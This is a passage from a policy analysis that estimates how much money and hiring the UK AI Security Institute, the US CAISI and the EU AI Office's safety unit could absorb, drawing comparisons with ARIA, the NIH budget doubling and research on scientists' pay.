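| AISI | £60 million ($81 million), before any of the £120 million | Not published; more than 150 in late 2024, by Axel Voss's count | More than 100 | About £400,000 ($540,000), if it has 150 | Not published |
| CAISI | $10 million | About 16 (estimate) | Not published | About $625,000 | Not published |
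| EU AI Office's AI Safety unit | No separate budget | About 40 | 21 to 40 | €175,000–€275,000 ($207,000–$325,000) | €7–11 million ($8–13 million), estimate |

The figures for money per employee are only roughly comparable. AISI's figure includes research grants, which need few staff. CAISI's is partly circular, because the estimate of 16 employees comes from budget figures. With 25 employees, CAISI would have $400,000 for each. The EU figure is low because it covers only one unit's staff and the main testing contracts, while the other two cover all of each body's work.

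### What $84 million would buy

IFP estimated the cost of staffing each job that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and Commerce Secretary Lutnick had given CAISI. It consulted members of leading evaluation organisations and compared its results with staffing at similar bodies, including AISI. A "limited" CAISI, at $26 million a year, would run basic tests on new American and foreign models and write baseline standards. An "equipped" one, at $84 million, would test more often and more thoroughly, work closely with the intelligence agencies, and help set up a centre where companies report AI-enabled attacks.

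The four groups of jobs in the larger version cost $52 million. IFP then adds support staff, 10 percent for overhead, and two further percentages of the resulting sum: 10 percent for contracts and grants and 8 percent for compute. If *P* is the cost of all staff, the total is

*P* × 1.10 × 1.18 = $84 million,

so *P* is about $64.7 million. At IFP's figure of about $350,000 per employee, this would pay for about 185 people.

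| Item | Cost | Employees at $350,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing AI expertise into government | $3.5 million | 10 |
| Developing tests and standards | $24.6 million | 70 |
| Running tests and monitoring the field | $13.7 million | 39 |
| Sharing findings, international standards and work with industry | $10.2 million | 29 |
| Support staff (the remainder) | $12.7 million | 36 |
| Overhead | $6.5 million | – |
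| Contracts and grants | $7.1 million | – |
| Compute | $5.7 million | – |
| Total | $84 million | About 185 |

All the headcounts, and the costs of support staff, overhead, contracts and compute, are inferred from IFP's total, so they may differ from the numbers in the spreadsheet IFP published with its estimate. For example, the number of support staff looks too high. IFP says it assumed one for every six to ten technical employees, but 36 for about 149 others is one for every four. With IFP's stated ratios, the total would be $74 million to $79 million. The remaining $5 million to $10 million may pay for leaders and briefing staff whom the ratios leave out, or IFP may have rounded up, since it describes the total as "up to $84M".

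At most about 109 of the 185 people would develop or run tests, because that count includes some who would write standards or study foreign AI projects instead. The $84 million would therefore pay for a body with much wider duties than testing. The two groups of jobs closest to testing would cost $38.3 million, or $62 million with their share of support, overhead, contracts and compute.

The $5.7 million for compute is about nine times the estimated cost of running 30 models on ten networks like Zero Energy. If each attempt ran ten times as long, the runs would use all of that money and leave none for retraining large open-weight models or for experiments to find the best set-up for each model.

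### The estimate's weak points

The estimate depends most on the share for outside contracts. IFP sets this at 10 percent of staff and overhead, or 8.5 percent of the whole budget. NIST planned to put 37 percent of CAISI's 2027 increase into contracts and other services. If CAISI kept 185 employees and spent 37 percent of its budget that way, it would need $122 million a year. In practice, contractors would replace some employees, so the total would rise by less. But IFP's staffing estimate is already low because it expects people outside government to be able to do much of the research, and the $7 million a year it allows for contracts would not fund much of that work.

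Other assumptions probably make the estimate too high. IFP assumes a salary of $195,200 for every employee, the top of the ordinary federal scale in 2025, and acknowledges that this is too much for administrators and too little for senior researchers. CAISI's 2027 request implies an average salary of about $156,000. At that average, the same 185 people would cost $67 million a year if other costs fell in proportion.

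IFP may also count some overhead twice. It multiplies a salary of $195,200 by 1.8 to get a full cost of $350,000, using a ratio taken from NIST's spending on its own operations. That ratio should already cover much of the cost of premises, equipment and administration, yet the model adds another 10 percent for overhead. Without the extra 10 percent, the total falls to about $76 million. The ratio itself may also be too high, because NIST runs physical laboratories, which probably cost more per scientist than offices for people who test software.

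The estimate could be too low if tests need replacing quickly. IFP expects engineers to finish most of the building work and then move to other jobs, but AISI's experience with its cyber networks makes this doubtful. IFP also assigns few staff to tests of general ability because it thinks companies already do these well. That saves money but leaves the government relying on the companies' own results.

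Finally, the model has no timetable. It gives the yearly cost of a body that already employs 185 people, and CAISI has perhaps 16.

### Other estimates

Representative Jay Obernolte's figure of about $100 million a year is a little higher. It would pay for about 220 people at IFP's ratios. Changing IFP's assumptions about salaries and contracts gives a range of $67 million to $122 million, which includes Obernolte's figure, so the two estimates don't really conflict.

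The requests from IFP, Voss and eight think tanks range from 160 to 220 people. Their similarity is weaker support for these numbers than it looks, because at least two of the requests take AISI as a standard, and nobody has publicly worked out whether AISI is the right size. IFP used AISI as one of its models and arrived at a budget almost equal to AISI's planned $81 million. Voss also had AISI in mind when he asked for more than 200 people in the EU AI Office's two enforcement units. The think tanks wrote to the Commission asking for 160 people in its testing team by 2030.

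For comparison, IFP calculates that if the United States devoted the same share of its government budget to testing as Britain does, it would spend $850 million a year. That would pay for about 1,900 people, more than 12 times the technical staff of all three bodies today. The comparison is a poor guide to need, because the number of new models to test doesn't depend on the size of a country's budget.

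All these estimates also assume that the Commerce Department can manage the growth. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, nearly two-fifths of the AI Action Plan's recommendations involve the department, which will face "immense institutional challenges" in carrying them out. Some of CAISI's new staff could end up working on those recommendations instead of on testing.

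### From a sum to a hiring rate

On IFP's ratios, each added employee lets CAISI use

$350,000 × 1.10 × 1.18 ≈ $454,000

more a year. The employee costs $350,000, and the rest goes to the overhead, contracts and compute that accompany the job. Forty net hires (new employees minus departures) therefore absorb about $18 million a year. They absorb only half of that in their first year if they arrive at an even pace, because the average newcomer works for six months of it.

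NIST's own plan for CAISI has a similar cost per post. Its $16.1 million increase would create 34 posts, at $472,000 each. NIST budgets less for each person's pay than IFP does, and more for contracts.

The time that CAISI would take to grow into each proposed budget depends on how fast it can hire:

| Proposed yearly budget | Increase over NIST's $11 million base | Net hires needed | At 20 a year | At 40 a year | At 60 a year |
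|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million (House bill) | $9 million | 20 | 1 year | 6 months | 4 months |
| $27 million (2027 request) | $16 million | 35 | 1.8 years | 11 months | 7 months |
| $84 million (IFP) | $73 million | 161 | 8 years | 4 years | 2.7 years |
| $100 million (Obernolte) | $89 million | 196 | 9.8 years | 4.9 years | 3.3 years |

AISI's record suggests that hiring 40 people a year is possible. It had about 90 technical staff 21 months after it opened, which is about 50 a year if none came from the taskforce that preceded it. If Voss's count was right, its total staff grew even faster. But unlike CAISI, AISI could hire foreigners and had exemptions from normal civil service pay.

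Forty newcomers would also disrupt CAISI much more than AISI. CAISI now has 16 employees, so each would have two or three newcomers to train, while AISI has 150, or about four for each newcomer. A limit on percentage growth may therefore be more realistic than a fixed number of hires. If CAISI could grow by half each year without its work suffering, it would have 24 people after one year, 36 after two and about 180 after six. If it could double each year, it would reach 180 in about three and a half years.

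### Staff who come for a few years

Departures set a ceiling as well as slowing growth. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress that CAISI should recruit talented people for "tours of duty", according to FedScoop. If every employee stays for the same number of years, staff numbers stop growing once a full year's hiring only replaces that year's leavers. The largest staff that a body can sustain is then

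*h* × *T*,

where *h* is the number of people it hires each year, including replacements, and *T* is the number of years each one stays.

| Average stay | Largest staff with 40 hires a year | Budget that this staff could use |
|---|---|---|
| Two years | 80 | $36 million |
| Three years | 120 | $55 million |
| Four years | 160 | $73 million |

If CAISI hired 40 people a year and each stayed for four years, it would level off at 160 staff, too few to fill 185 posts. To keep 185 posts filled, it would need to hire 46 people a year if they stayed for four years, or 93 if they stayed for two. Longer contracts would therefore increase the amount of money CAISI could use, as faster hiring would. At 40 hires a year, extending the average stay from two years to three would add 40 people.

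### The American request

CAISI could probably spend most of the $16 million increase even if hiring went badly. NIST budgeted $5.1 million in pay and benefits for the equivalent of 25 full-time employees in the first year. If CAISI hired only 20 people, spread evenly over the year, it would have the equivalent of 10 full-time employees and spend about $2 million on them. The unspent $3.1 million would be 19 percent of the increase. The money not budgeted for pay and benefits is for contracts, equipment and other costs, and NIST could in principle commit it regardless of hiring.

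The usefulness of those contracts is less certain, because somebody has to specify and check the work. The number of employees CAISI would need depends on the share of the new money that goes to outside work. If staff, overhead and compute cost as much per person as in IFP's model, CAISI would need 35 employees to use the $16 million at IFP's outside share of 8.5 percent, 24 at NIST's 37 percent and 19 at 50 percent. At 50 percent, each employee would be responsible for about $420,000 of contracts a year.

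CAISI might also obtain money beyond what Congress sets aside for it. IFP suggests using a Commerce Department fund for non-recurring expenses, which typically provides tens of millions of dollars a year. Such a fund is better suited to building test networks than to paying salaries. Ten million dollars would build about 18 networks at the estimated price of Zero Energy, although CAISI would need more than one contractor to build them and people to run them afterwards. Other agencies could also pay CAISI to test models for them under the Economy Act, which lets one federal agency buy services from another. This would provide money at short notice, but CAISI would have to do the extra work with its existing staff.

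NIST could also move money from its other laboratories. IFP calculates that NIST's leaders have discretion over about 70 percent of its main research account. Raising CAISI's funding from $11 million to $84 million would take $73 million, or 10 percent of the $725.4 million that Gates and Szakal list for NIST's laboratories in the House bill. NIST might be able to find that money, but it would have to cut other research that Congress wants.

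### The extra £120 million for AISI

If the extra £120 million from HM Treasury covers the three years to March 2030, AISI has to spend an average of £40 million more each year. On IFP's ratios, each added employee would account for about £336,000 of spending a year, so AISI would eventually need 119 more employees of all kinds.

They could not all start in April 2027. If AISI adds *n* people a year at an even pace, it gets half a year's work from each of the first year's recruits, and by the end of the third year it has paid for

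(0.5 + 1.5 + 2.5) × *n* = 4.5*n*

extra years of work. Forty a year gives 180 years of work, which would absorb £61 million. The table shows how the result changes if AISI hires at a different rate or sends more of the money outside:

| Net hires a year | Spent by March 2030 with 8.5% going to contractors | With 37% | With 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | £30 million | £44 million | £55 million |
| 40 | £61 million | £88 million | £111 million |
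| 80 | All £120 million | All £120 million, before the end | All £120 million, before the end |

AISI could do a little better than this if it starts recruiting before April 2027. It may also spend more per person than IFP expects. If AISI has 150 staff, it now spends an average of £400,000 per person, and at that rate 40 net hires a year would use £72 million.

Spending the full sum on AISI's own staff would require 80 net hires a year, which is faster than its technical staff has ever grown. AISI could instead send half of the money to contractors and hire about 43 people a year. Its research grants could absorb the remainder more easily still, but they would produce few tests by 2030.

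If AISI added 40 people a year for three years, it would have 120 more staff, who would account for £40 million of spending a year. DSIT's funding plan for AISI ends in March 2030, so AISI could reach that date with half of the £120 million unspent and more staff than its old budget would support. To avoid this, the government could let AISI keep the unspent money for later years, or promise a higher permanent budget before AISI recruits.

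### The planned EU posts

The EU AI Office expects to recruit roughly 40 contract agents in 2027, which would use much less money. At €100,000 to €200,000 each, they would cost €4 million to €8 million a year, but only half of that in 2027 if they started at an even pace through the year.

Many of the new hires will be lawyers or operations staff. If 10 to 20 are technology specialists, pay for technical work would rise by €1 million to €4 million a year. Even €4 million is less than a tenth of what AISI receives.

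The office could absorb more money through contracts. Its current contracts are worth about €3 million a year, or €75,000 for each member of the AI Safety unit. If one specialist can supervise €500,000 of testing work a year, ten recruits could supervise €5 million a year, more than all the existing contracts. That assumes slightly more work per specialist than in the American case with half the money going to outside contractors. The Commission would have to open another tender to spend the money, and the last one took eight months to produce any work.

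### ARIA's first years

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) shows that early budgets for a new body can be unreliable. Its programme directors each design a research programme and choose teams to carry it out. The business department that first oversaw ARIA planned to give it £800 million by March 2026 (BEIS, 2022). The department had allocated £50 million for 2021–22, but ARIA did not begin work until January 2023.

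| Financial year | First allocation | Later target or limit | Outturn | Outturn as a share of first allocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | £125 million | £3 million | £0.6 million | 0.5% |
| 2023–24 | £150 million | £7.5 million | £7.9 million | 5% |
| 2024–25 | £200 million | £27.6 million | £30.7 million | 15% |
| 2025–26 | £300 million | £183.9 million | £152.3 million | 51% |

Over the four years, ARIA spent about £192 million, a quarter of its first allocations. Its *Annual Report + Accounts 2023–24* attributes the early shortfall largely to a late start. The first programme directors arrived in October 2023, so ARIA had hardly anything to fund before then. Nearly half of its spending up to March 2024 was on staff.

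Measured against the later targets, ARIA slightly overspent in both 2023–24 and 2024–25, because the government had already cut the targets to match what ARIA could spend. The same could happen with AISI. If the government ever publishes AISI's outturn, it would be useful to compare it with both the allocation announced at the start and the final limit for the year.

ARIA signed contracts well before it paid out much money. ARIA's *Annual Report 2024–2025* reports £295 million in research agreements at the end of March 2025, almost ten times the agency's spending that year. Research spending then rose from £16.5 million to £128.5 million in one year, while the staff grew only from 61 to 86, according to ARIA's *Annual Report + Accounts 2025—26* (2026).

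That is a much faster rise in spending than any of the hiring calculations allow. ARIA managed it because other organisations do the research. In 2025–26 it spent about £1.5 million on research per employee. AISI could spend grant money in a similar way, but tests with secret material or unreleased models need its own staff or a few trusted contractors. If AISI's staff grew by 25 a year, as ARIA's did, the new employees would account for only £38 million of the £120 million by March 2030.

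AISI also starts from a better position than ARIA did, because it already has staff, working tests and relationships with developers. It is therefore unlikely to spend only 5 percent of an allocation. A delay of about a year between winning new money and spending most of it seems more plausible, at least for grants and contracts.

Some underspending is deliberate. ARIA does not try to spend up to its limit, and it moves money away from disappointing projects. In January 2026, it forecast spending of about £150 million for the year, and actual spending was very close to that. A testing body with the same freedom could stop building a test network that had become too easy, whereas one that risked losing whatever it had not spent by March might finish the network anyway.

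Rigid rules can waste money that other projects could have used. UK Research and Innovation, the main public research funder, refused to let any of its infrastructure projects bring spending forward between November 2023 and July 2025, although it knew that others were running late. As a result, it underspent by £81 million, or 18 percent, according to *DSIT's investment in research infrastructure* (National Audit Office, 2026). DSIT has since adopted a more flexible approach, but AISI now belongs to the Cabinet Office and may not benefit from it. If the hiring estimates above are right, AISI would spend its new money slowly at first and quickly later, so a ban on moving money between years could cost it a large part of the £120 million.

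### The doubling of the NIH budget

Grants can become harder to win when research funding stops growing, as they did after the best-known surge in American research funding. Congress doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most of the country's public medical research, from about $13.6 billion in 1998 to about $27 billion in 2003. Universities put up buildings and took on more young researchers. Then the budget stopped growing and inflation began to reduce its value. More scientists were competing for the money, and the share of grant applications that succeeded fell from about 30 percent in 2003 to about 20 percent in 2006.

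NIH spent the money without trouble, but people whose jobs depended on further growth had difficulty later, when that growth did not come. AISI would face a smaller version of this problem in 2030 if its extra money ended after three years. CAISI could face it sooner, because Congress sets its budget one year at a time and could fund 34 new posts in 2027 and cut them in 2028.

The testing bodies would probably find it harder than NIH did to spend a sudden increase. NIH gives most of its money to outside researchers, and thousands of laboratories were able to expand at once, while the testing bodies employ their own people and depend on a few specialised suppliers. They are also trying to grow much faster. NIH's budget rose by about 15 percent a year, while CAISI's request would multiply its budget by about two and a half in a single year and AISI's could rise by 67 percent. However, the fixed-term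 contracts that make it harder for CAISI to keep staff would also make a later cut less painful, because staff numbers would fall as contracts ended.

### When new money raises pay

Some new research money pays for the same work at a higher price. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998), the economist Austan Goolsbee compared US government research spending with the pay of scientists and engineers. Most research money goes to salaries, and the number of trained people changes slowly, so extra spending pushed up their pay. He concluded that the usual estimates of what research funding achieves could be 30 to 50 percent too high.

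If AISI's increase had an effect of that size, £40 million a year would buy only as much extra work as £27 million to £31 million does at today's prices.

The effect should be smaller than that for most machine-learning engineers. Goolsbee studied spending by the US government, which paid for a large part of all American research, and found the strongest effects in fields tied to defence, such as aeronautical engineering. AI companies largely determine what machine-learning engineers earn, and the 115 or so extra technical staff that the three bodies want are a tiny part of the demand. The pay ceilings at CAISI and the EU AI Office also prevent them from directly using a larger budget to pay much higher salaries.

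Contractors have no such ceilings. The three bodies buy biological and cyber tests from a small number of organisations, and training more people for that work takes years. If all three place larger orders in 2027, the suppliers could raise their prices or their best people's pay before they can do much more testing. The calculations in which AISI or CAISI spends half of its new money on contractors assume constant prices, so they probably overstate how much extra testing that money would buy in the first year or two.
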